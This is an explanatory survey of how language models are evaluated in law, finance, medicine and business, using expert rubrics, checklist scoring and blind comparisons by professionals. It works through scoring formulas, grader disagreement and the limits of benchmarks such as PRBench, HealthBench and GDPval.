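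This makes sense if the aim is to judge the justification as a professional product. Appeal courts review a judge's written reasons without knowing what else influenced the judge. Similarly, a doctor can check that the gout patient has weak kidneys and that naproxen would harm them without knowing how the model works. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses "expressed" clinical reasoning to mean what a response shows, as distinct from how the model produced it.

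*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a five-point scale for such reasoning. A response scores 4 if the evidence supports every clinically important inference, and 1 if a fundamental error invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment. Each step has to be defensible given the evidence available at that point, but it doesn't need strict proof, because doctors have to reason from probabilities.

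Inferring what the model computed requires evidence beyond a grade for its written explanation. Suppose a model recommends prednisolone for every patient with gout and then writes whatever justification fits the case. Its explanation for the woman with weak kidneys could deserve full marks, but grading it would not reveal this pattern, which would be dangerous for a patient with an infected joint.

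T-FIX measures which features a model's explanations mention, and these may differ from the features the model used to reach its answer. A model could use a patient's age without mentioning it, or mention age when it had no effect on the answer. Havaldar and colleagues don't separate the two when they conclude from T-FIX that leading models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning.

A more direct test is to change a fact that the model cites and see whether its answer changes. If the model rejects naproxen because of the woman's kidneys, it should be more willing to recommend the drug when her kidneys are healthy. The result is evidence of what the model responds to, but it isn't conclusive. At 74, she has a higher risk of stomach bleeding from naproxen, so the model might reasonably still avoid it even if her kidneys influenced the original answer.

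*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 MedQA questions, explanations for correct answers were often less faithful to what had caused the answer than explanations for incorrect ones. The same difficulty may help explain this result, because exam writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis. A model that has recognised the diagnosis may keep its answer when one clue is removed, so that clue looks irrelevant even if the model used it.

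A hospital can have experts grade a model's explanations to find out whether its advice is well argued, but it should test the model on cases with infected joints to find out whether it will notice one.

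## Benchmarks graded with expert rubrics

Most questions from clients and patients come without a court judgment or a professor's model answer to grade against, so some benchmarks have an expert write a rubric for each question. A model judge usually applies the rubric.

The main example in law and finance is PRBench (Professional Reasoning Bench), from the data company Scale AI. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). The legal experts all had law degrees. The finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst (CFA) qualification or at least six years' experience.

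### Writing the questions and criteria

The benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues contains 600 questions about finance and 500 about law. They wanted problems that professionals or their clients would care about, and discouraged exam-like questions. In one published example, a New Hampshire lawyer wants the best pretrial strategy for a client who used a phone to film a police officer after a warrantless search of the client's house. The client faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns, in which open models wrote the earlier replies and only the final response is graded.

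Each author also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good response, following five rules. The table shows how a rubric for the woman with gout might break each rule.

| Rule | Criterion that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Each criterion is correct. | "Recommends allopurinol alone for the attack" |
| Together, the criteria cover everything that matters, without repetition. | "Warns against naproxen", followed by "Says not to take naproxen" |
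| Each covers a single point. | "Recommends prednisolone and daily blood sugar tests" |
| Most readers would agree on whether a response meets it. | "Explains the risks well" |
| It contains all the information the grader needs. | "Gives the correct dose", without stating the dose |

The author then gives each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding 0. To keep the weights consistent, the author first chooses one of six levels of importance. Weights of +8 to +10 are for content the response would fail without, and +1 to +3 are for optional improvements. Negative weights are for things that a good response would not contain. An irrelevant digression might have a weight of −1 to −3, and harmful advice −8 to −10.

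A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for breaches of the rules. Finally, independent experts judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The average task has almost 18 criteria, so they disputed about one per task.

This check is less effective at finding gaps and repetition, because the experts judged the criteria one at a time. Four criteria in the New Hampshire rubric, each worth at least 8 points, reward versions of the argument that the officer could not reasonably expect privacy. Each criterion is defensible, but together they give that argument a great deal of weight.

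### Calculating the score

Suppose an expert writes five criteria for grading responses about the gout patient. One response recommends prednisolone, explains the problem with colchicine and advises testing her blood sugar, but also tells her to keep naproxen for later attacks. Another reads only "Prednisolone by mouth for five days."

| Criterion | Weight | Dangerous response | Bare response |
|---|---|---|---|
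| Recommends a short course of oral prednisolone | +10 | Met | Met |
| Warns that naproxen could damage her kidneys | +7 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains that full-dose colchicine would accumulate | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises testing her blood sugar | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends naproxen for later attacks | −8 | Met | Not met |

PRBench divides the points earned by the most that a response could earn:

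score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Dangerous response: (10 + 5 + 3 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 10/25 = 0.40
Bare response: 10/25 = 0.40

A response can score below zero. One that met only the naproxen criterion would get −8/25 = −0.32. A model's overall score is the average over all the questions, or 0 if that average is negative.

Akyürek and colleagues also propose a min-normalised score, which measures how far a response is above the worst possible result. If N is the total size of the negative weights, ignoring the minus sign, then:

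min-normalised score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met + N) / (sum of the positive weights + N)

Dangerous response: (10 + 8) / (25 + 8) = 18/33 = 0.55
Empty response: (0 + 8) / (25 + 8) = 8/33 = 0.24

An empty response no longer scores zero because it avoids recommending naproxen, which is better than the worst possible response.

The new formula makes the score depend less on how an expert words a criterion. Suppose the expert had replaced "Recommends naproxen", worth −8, with "Does not recommend naproxen", worth +8. The ordinary formula would then give the dangerous response 18/33 and the empty one 8/33, the same as their min-normalised scores. Akyürek and colleagues use the min-normalised score to compare categories of criteria, because some questions have only negative criteria in a category. The main PRBench results use the ordinary formula, so the two sets of figures aren't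 comparable.

### PRBench results

When PRBench came out in 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hard subsets, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Low scores were guaranteed there because Akyürek and colleagues had chosen the questions on which the same 20 models did worst.

By early December 2026, the best legal score on Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a scale of 0 to 100, had risen by about 11 points. The leaderboard scores appear to cover the full set of legal questions, since GPT-5 scores far higher there than the 0.36 it got on the hard ones.

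| Model | Legal score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra surprisingly scores six points below GPT-5, a much older model from the same company. Weaker legal knowledge seems an unlikely cause. The newer model may write shorter answers or omit obvious points, but the scores alone don't show whether it does. Claude Fable 5.2 also scores well below Fable 5.1, although Scale AI ran Fable 5.2 at a lower reasoning setting.

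Scale AI lists three persistent weaknesses in models: process transparency and auditability, handling uncertainty, and field-specific diligence. Process transparency and auditability is a finance category that covers whether a response shows its formulas, steps and sources so that another professional can check them. Models did better at following instructions and giving practical advice.

Overall scores can also hide large differences between models. On a group of criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 only 0.16. Web search didn't reliably improve scores. On the hard legal questions, it raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models that did worse relied too much on the sources they found instead of giving a coherent answer.

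### HealthBench

PRBench takes its scoring from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The users in these conversations include patients and health professionals.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains the benchmark's format. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. None of these axes is reasoning or justification, so a response can score well without explaining its advice unless a criterion requires an explanation. The HealthBench Consensus subset has 3,671 conversations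 with criteria that several physicians agreed on, though physicians often disagree when they apply them. The HealthBench Hard subset has 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models.

In one conversation, a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting, has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure. Ravichandran and colleagues marked the response of their own product, an assistant called DR. INFO:

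| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | Not met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Met |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | Not met |

The response earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. The first two criteria are near opposites, so leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points. This overlap makes a serious omission hard to offset, but it would break PRBench's rule against penalising the same mistake twice.

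Studies also differ in how they treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues' scoring code raises each negative score to zero before averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses a later version of HealthBench called HealthBench Professional, applies this minimum only to the final average, as PRBench does. If one response scores −0.12 and another 0.60, the average is 0.30 by the first method and 0.24 by the second. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used the code as printed, some of that lead may come from raising negative scores to zero.

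The choice of grader can matter even more. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench Hard scores under different graders. The score was 11.6 points higher with Gemma-4-31B as the grader than the score OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, and 27.4 points higher with Qwen3-30B-A3B. HealthBench results are therefore comparable only if they use the same grader and formula.

### ExpertLongBench

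HealthBench and PRBench give each conversation its own list of criteria. ExpertLongBench uses one checklist for all documents of the same type, such as the 26-item checklist for court case summaries. The benchmark has 1,050 examples across 11 tasks in fields including law, medicine, finance and chemistry. For each example, an expert's reference document provides the correct content for the checklist.

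Ruan and colleagues call their scoring method CLEAR. It has three steps:

1. A model goes through the expert's reference and extracts what it contains for each item on the checklist.
2. A model does the same for the response under test.
3. A model judge compares the two extracts for each item, in both directions.

The second comparison is necessary because one extract may contain everything in the other and more. Recall is the share of items for which the response contains all the information in the reference. Precision is the share of items for which the reference contains all the information in the response. A simplified checklist for the gout patient shows how this works.

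| Item | Reference | Response | Counts towards recall | Counts towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Prednisolone for five days | Prednisolone | No | Yes |
| Drugs to avoid | Naproxen | Naproxen and full-dose colchicine | Yes | No |
| Monitoring | Daily blood sugar tests | Daily blood sugar tests | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up | In one week | In three months | No | No |

Recall and precision are both 2/4, so F1, which combines them, is also 0.50. But the response covers all four items, so a grader who checked only for headings would have given it full marks. Ruan and colleagues found the same problem in real responses. Models produced content for more than 67% of the items, but the best of the first 11 models they tested had an average F1 of only 26.8 out of 100. In summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, greater coverage was even associated with lower F1. For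 the version they presented at ICLR 2026, they tested 15 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.4.

The score is low partly because the comparison is strict. The response in the table warns about colchicine, which is correct and useful, but it loses precision because the expert didn't mention it. A second expert who chose different details would lose marks in the same way.

### A comparison on five clinical scenarios

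*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, July 2026), a small study, tested whether models get the most important points right. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios, such as a cardiac arrest during brain surgery. For each, a clinician drafted an ideal answer and broke it into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed the rubric. Experts then marked responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the 184 criteria.

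All three models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions. They met only 28–42% of the criteria for reasoning and 39–45% of those for safety. Claude had the best average weighted score, at 0.47, followed by GPT at 0.38 and Gemini at 0.37.

Some of the failures were clinically serious. In one scenario, a patient had been taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller with two other drugs, a combination that can cause kidney failure. None of the models identified the combination as the cause or explained that the failing kidneys would clear the painkiller more slowly. A tired doctor could easily miss these omissions in a well-formatted treatment plan.

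Ismail and colleagues report, as their main finding, that models met trivial criteria and missed critical ones, which they call an inversion of clinical priority. The pooled results for the three models support a narrower claim.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 36% |
| 4 | 21 | 33% |
| 5 | 108 | 35% |

The share hardly changes from weight 3 upwards, so the models were no worse at critical points than at moderately important ones. The models were good at trivial points, and the apparent inversion depends on 11 easy criteria.

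The low scores also partly reflect how Ismail and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if the three models averaged less than 0.60 on it. Because the critical criteria carried 70% of the available points, this rule favored scenarios in which models miss critical points. One scenario, about a woman with asthma, a twin pregnancy and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that five scenarios are too few to rank the models.

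### Points that offset a fatal error

Both responses about gout scored 0.40, although one could damage the patient's kidneys and the other was merely brief. Adding up points allows this because credit for good advice can cancel the penalty for bad advice. PRBench's negative weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. The naproxen criterion would need a weight of −18 to bring the dangerous response's score down to zero, but the lowest weight allowed is −10.

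Negative weights also work only if the rubric's writer anticipates the error. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, warns that rubrics don't catch every fundamental error. If a model recommended prednisolone at ten times the usual dose, it would get full marks for the treatment under the gout rubric. One finance rubric published by Akyürek and colleagues, on how a bank should prepare for a shortage of cash, has 17 criteria, none of them negative. Bad advice therefore lowers the score only if it replaces something that would have earned points.

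Some benchmarks give safety more weight. In *WHBench* (2026), which covers women's health, a response gains 6 points for meeting one of the safety criteria and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for bad formatting. The developers say that a well-formatted but dangerous response therefore can't score well. This is likely but not certain, because the response can still gain points on other criteria.

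A must-pass criterion is a firmer solution. If recommending naproxen meant automatic failure, the dangerous response would score 0 and the bare one would still score 0.40. Other benchmarks are stricter. According to *InclusionMed*, a response in PhysicianBench must pass every checkpoint in a case. This suits procedures in which one missed step ruins the result, but it is harsh on advice, because a response that meets almost every criterion still fails, even if it left out only an optional detail or the grader made a single mistake. All-or-nothing marking of differential diagnoses has the same problem. It seems better to have a few must-pass criteria for serious harm and give partial credit for everything else.

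### Longer answers collect more criteria

As on MedThink-Bench, a longer response has more chances to earn points, which can put human experts at a disadvantage. The clinicians who wrote reference answers for *WHBench* used 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500.

Longer answers don't always score higher. In the original PRBench tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote almost twice as much as the best models. But completeness matters. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes a medical model, found that the starting model lost points on HealthBench mostly by leaving things out rather than by incurring penalties. Training it to include the missing points raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601. However, on the cases where the new version did worse, its score fell by 0.252, so the developers discarded it, cleaned up the training data and eventually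 reached 0.662.

HealthBench Professional has a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, where s is the ordinary score, L is the number of characters and c is a constant:

adjusted score = s − c × (L − 2,000)

For HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 8 points out of 100. The medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer on that test, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2. Calculating back from these lengths gives unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so the adjustment reversed their order.

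The formula penalises a necessary warning as much as padding of the same length, but the penalty for a useful addition is small. A 200-character warning lowers the score by about 1.6 points. If it meets a criterion worth 5 of a possible 50 points, it also adds 10 points, so including it still raises the score. The correction mainly penalises text that meets no criteria. Oddly, the formula as written would give an empty answer about 16 points out of 100 on HealthBench Hard.

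### Arguments the author did not expect

A good answer can also lose points because the rubric's author had a different one in mind. A doctor might treat the woman's gout with a steroid injection into the joint, which is a recognised alternative to tablets. That answer would earn nothing on the gout rubric's 10-point criterion, which specifies oral prednisolone.

The New Hampshire rubric may have this problem. It gives 6 points for saying that the police search was potentially illegal, but it treats any mention of pretrial motions, such as a motion to suppress evidence, as critically detrimental. The author may have had a good reason, since the recording belongs to the client and helps the defence. But another lawyer asked for a strategy before trial might well discuss such motions, and would lose at least 8 points for doing so.

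*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), identifies tasks with several valid answers as a limit of rubrics in general. It covers a proposal to list possible errors instead of required points, because good answers may differ widely but mostly avoid the same mistakes. For the gout patient, the criterion "Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for her kidneys" would allow tablets or an injection but still catch naproxen. The survey also describes a problem with adding up criteria as though they were independent. A response that recommends naproxen and daily blood sugar tests would get 3 points for the tests, although their purpose is to monitor a steroid that the response never recommended.

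*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rubrics can miss quality that experts recognise. The study used models to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored the answers against rubrics and also picked the better answer in pairs. Their picks had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with only 0.150 for their rubric scores.

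This doesn't show that every rubric performs so badly. The developers decided what counted as higher quality when they had the answers written, and the rubrics may have mostly covered other things. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't tell a developer what was wrong with the other one. *SoK* notes that graders can combine rubrics with pairwise comparison. On US law exams, a model judge that used a rubric to compare pairs of answers did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

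### New cases and built-in standards

The New Hampshire rubric is of little use for a wiretapping case in Massachusetts, where the statute is different. Each new case needs new criteria, and hiring experts to write them is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months to build.

*Health-SCORE* instead uses a list of general criteria that apply to many questions, which two experts checked over several weeks. The criterion "Includes unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice" suits almost any patient, but the grader must work out what is unsafe. Other criteria are more specific, and one requires a combination of treatments that could be wrong for the woman with gout. The method therefore also depends on choosing the right criteria for each question.

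Models can also write the criteria. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities and uses a small model to turn the physicians' replies into rubrics. The benchmark had 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, and the best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. New cases make memorisation less likely, but each rubric can only be as complete as the physicians' replies. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, models tend to write criteria about format and length and neglect feasibility and safety. In one benchmark the survey covers, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones made judges 27% more accurate on average.

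However, criteria written by people reflect the writers' own standards. In the pre-eclampsia scenario, one criterion concerned labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways. Ismail and colleagues wanted the models to call it relatively contraindicated in asthma, meaning that its benefits may outweigh the risk. The models called it contraindicated and failed the criterion. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously, but that means more than 80% did not. A more cautious doctor might have written a criterion that the models' answer met.

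*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests business decisions in Europe and shows how much an author's standards can affect a comparison with people. 47 experts wrote its 413 questions from their own experience, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. Experts graded the responses of six models without knowing which model had written them. They marked the checklist, rated five qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules from 1 to 5, and ranked the responses. A response solved the task if it averaged at least 3 on the ratings and met at least 60% of the checklist. Good writing therefore couldn't make up for a poor checklist score, but a response could pass without meeting the most important requirement, because all requirements counted equally.

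The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, and Mistral Large solved 18.4%. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts solved 92.4%. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the models are well below professional standards.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Question writers had to revise each question, its checklist or both until answers from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favours requirements that models are unlikely to meet. More importantly, the people who wrote the questions and checklists also wrote the human answers, so it is unsurprising that those answers met 94.9% of the requirements.

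The rankings are better evidence of the experts' performance because they didn't depend directly on the checklist. Graders preferred the human answer to all six models' responses 74% of the time. To find out how well a professional would score on the checklist, Arnal and colleagues would need answers from experts who had never seen it.

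## Blind comparisons and ratings by practising professionals

A rubric covers only what its author thought of in advance. Evaluators can instead show a professional two answers and ask which is better, much as the graders of EuroExec ranked business advice. The professional can then credit a good point that nobody expected, or reject an answer for a fault that no criterion covers.

In a blind evaluation, practising professionals judge two answers to the same task, based on the same documents. The researchers remove the authors' names and shuffle the order so that neither author's answer always comes first. The graders choose the better answer, sometimes with the option of a tie, or rate each answer on a scale.

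### Counting wins and ties

Suppose doctors compare two models on 100 cases. They prefer model A on 40 and model B on 30, and they call the other 30 ties. Researchers could report this result in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | wins / all cases | 40% | 30% |
| Wins or ties | (wins + ties) / all cases | 70% | 60% |
| Ties count half | (wins + ties / 2) / all cases | 55% | 45% |
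| Ties left out | wins / (wins + losses) | 57% | 43% |

Neither a model's win rate nor its rate of wins or ties means much unless the reader also knows how many ties there were. Model A wins or ties in 70% of cases, but model B does so in 60%, so A's lead is smaller than the 70% alone suggests. If t is the share of ties, two equally good models each score (1 + t)/2 on wins or ties and (1 − t)/2 on wins alone. Here t is 30%, which gives 65% and 35%.

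Confirming a small lead also takes many comparisons. With 70 decided cases, the 95% confidence interval for model A's 57% win rate runs from about 46% to 69%, so the models could be equally good. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 380 decided cases.

### CLEVER

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two medical models from the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Doctors wrote 500 new cases, which no model could have memorised. The cases covered four tasks in roughly equal numbers: summarising patient records, extracting facts from clinical notes, answering questions about research papers, and answering open medical questions with no source text.

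Physicians judged factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness separately. For each, they could choose either model, "neutral" if the answers differed little, or "none" if neither answer was good enough. The results for each task compare the 8-billion-parameter medical model with GPT-4o. Where two percentages appear, the medical model's is first.

| Task | Factuality | Clinical relevance | Conciseness |
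|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 47% v 25% | 48% v 25% | 42% v 25% |
| Extraction | 35% v 24% | Ahead by 12 points | Ahead by 13 points |
| Research questions | Well ahead | Often neutral | – |
| Open questions | Ahead by 5 points | Not ahead | – |

According to the article's abstract, doctors preferred the small model "45% to 92% more often". These figures are relative differences (48% is 92% more than 25%, for example), so they sound larger than the actual leads of 11 to 23 percentage points. If each task had 125 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the lead in factuality would be about 8 to 36 points for summaries and −2 to 24 points for extraction. The small model's advantage in summarising is therefore fairly secure, but its other advantages may not be.

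The physicians also disagreed about which answers were more factual. On a shared sample, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the formula. This statistic measures agreement between raters, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. Each physician's own judgements were fairly stable, though, and they repeated about 83% of their choices when they judged the same answers again two weeks later.

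Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, which trained both medical models, yet the article declares no conflict of interest. It describes the physicians as the company's employees in one place and as external contractors in another. Blinding makes it harder for them to favour the company's model, but they might have recognised it by its short answers. Kocaman acknowledges that the models' training focused on brevity, which may explain their lead in conciseness. Asking GPT-4o to be brief might have closed some of that gap.

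### Physicians' ratings of MedGemma

Graders can also rate each answer separately. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated the answers to each open-ended medical question. They rated 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's responses as factually inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for its general-purpose parent, Gemma 3 4B.

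Sellergren and colleagues, who work for Google, describe this as a relative decrease of about 17%, which is 3.1 percentage points in absolute terms. The study lists 130 open-ended questions among its test sets. With that many questions, the difference is four responses, or 12 of 390 ratings. Even if all 390 ratings were independent, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 8 points, so the study doesn't establish that the medical model is more accurate when it writes its own answers. The gap is smaller than on MedQA, which would fit MedGemma's steep fall when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, but the two scales aren't directly comparable.

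One advantage of the ratings over a comparison is that they show about one response in seven contained an error. A hospital would want to know this even if MedGemma had won every comparison.

### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies blind comparison to longer pieces of work. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector, the researchers took the mainly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, nurses, pharmacists, film editors and concierges.

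Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet. The main results use 220 of these tasks, each of which would take a professional almost seven hours on average. Each model attempted every task three times. Three graders from the same occupation then compared each attempt with the human deliverable, without labels, and explained their choices in writing. This gave nine comparisons per task for each model.

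In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Graders preferred the human's work in the rest. Scores have since risen quickly. A later conference poster on *GDPval* gives the top model about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures all count ties in the model's favour. The poster treats 50% as parity with experts, but that threshold is too low if there are many ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, shows the plain win rate by default. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which builds on the benchmark to estimate how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, also credits a model with a task's dollar value whether it wins or ties.

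OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a newer model, has no GDPval score in its tables. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran the model on its own version of the GDPval tasks and found it about 45 Elo points behind the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so the newer model may have rated lower because it did less work.

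### How far the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the grader prefers the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human. Agreement between two graders with scores H1 and H2 is:

agreement = the average of 1 − |H1 − H2|

If one grader prefers the model and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5. Agreement among human graders averaged 70.8%, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

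Agreement of 70.8% is lower than it sounds, because two graders who guessed independently, but preferred the model at the same rate as each other, would agree at least 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider chance-corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because the scores have an order, although alpha has versions for ordered scales. Averaging over many graders makes the overall win rate much more reliable than any one verdict, so a hospital can't conclude much from one doctor's preference on one case.

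### What a win rate is worth in time

A win rate against professionals can be turned into an estimate of time saved. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's own time and w the win rate. The formula in *GDPval* is then:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

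On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The model was 90 times faster than the expert, but using it would make the work only about 12% faster, because most of the time is spent checking and redoing its output. With these review times, a model with a win rate below about 28% adds more time than it saves. At GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9%, the same calculation gives about 174 minutes, less than half the expert's time.

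The formula assumes that the reviewer can tell a good deliverable from a bad one, but the graders often disagreed about which deliverables were good. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, it also does not account for catastrophic mistakes. If a reviewer misses the error and the woman with gout takes naproxen, any harm to her matters more than the minutes saved.

### Why an answer won, and whether it was safe

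Suppose a doctor compares two treatment plans for the same patient. One recommends naproxen in a single dense paragraph. The other recommends full-dose colchicine under clear headings, with a follow-up schedule. The doctor might prefer the second, and the study would record a win, even though either plan could harm the patient. The "none" option in CLEVER guards against this. On factuality, doctors chose "none" for about 6% of summaries and 8% of extraction cases, which a forced choice would have counted as wins.

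Patwardhan and colleagues looked for dangerous work by having other experts rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic if someone used it | about 3% |
| Bad, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Acceptable, but worse than the human's | about 48% |
| Better than the human's after all | about 23% |

Most losses were therefore fairly harmless. But the experts rated only the model deliverables that lost, so the table omits any dangerous model work that beat a poor human effort, as well as any dangerous work by humans. This means we can't compare how often models and humans produce dangerous work.

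The conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues sorts the graders' written reasons into types, which gives some idea of why GPT-5 lost. As a share of all samples, missing content accounted for 5.4%, broken formatting for 5.1% and factual errors for only 2.2%. The low share of factual errors may mean that GPT-5 rarely got facts wrong, but it may also mean that graders notice a broken table more easily than a wrong figure.

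Better presentation clearly helps a model win comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its layout, avoid odd characters and cut needless words, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Before that, black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, so not all of the gain came from appearance. A client would reasonably object to black squares in a report, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model reasons well about kidneys should be able to tell how much of the model's lead comes from layout.

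None of these studies isolated the effect of length. In CLEVER, doctors judge conciseness separately from factuality, so they can mark down a long answer without lowering its factuality score. A more direct test would give graders two versions of the same answer, one of them padded.

Raters may also prefer a persuasive explanation that is wrong. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite containing a fair number of errors. They conclude that evaluators should assess persuasiveness and correctness separately.

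### When graders can tell who wrote the answer

A response's style can reveal which model wrote it even after names are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues observe that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They cleaned the file names but left the text alone to avoid changing what they were testing. They accept that graders may have inferred the author, but neither they nor Kocaman report how often this happened.

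Graders who recognise a model's work could distort the results in either direction. Suppose a model is as good as the professionals and there are no ties, so its win rate should be 50%. If graders recognise its work in 30% of comparisons and always choose the professional's work in those cases, its win rate falls to 0.7 × 50% = 35%, or rises to 65% if they always choose the model's.

Researchers could measure this by asking graders, after each choice, which answer they think came from a model. A rate of correct guesses well above 50% would be a warning but not proof of bias, since graders may guess correctly by assuming that the worse answer is the model's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that deliverables by weaker models were easier to tell from human work. It would help to ask graders for their reasons too, because a guess based on em dashes has very different implications from one based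 on a tax error.

### A human baseline for accountants

When answers can be checked, researchers can give professionals the same test as the model instead of running a blind comparison. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes such a trial by Mercor, a company that sells evaluations and expert-made data to AI developers. Twelve licensed accountants, who averaged about five and a half years' experience, closed a company's monthly accounts in four scenarios. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

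The accountants scored about 37% on average. Individual scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the US median wage. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's perfect score left no room for improvement.

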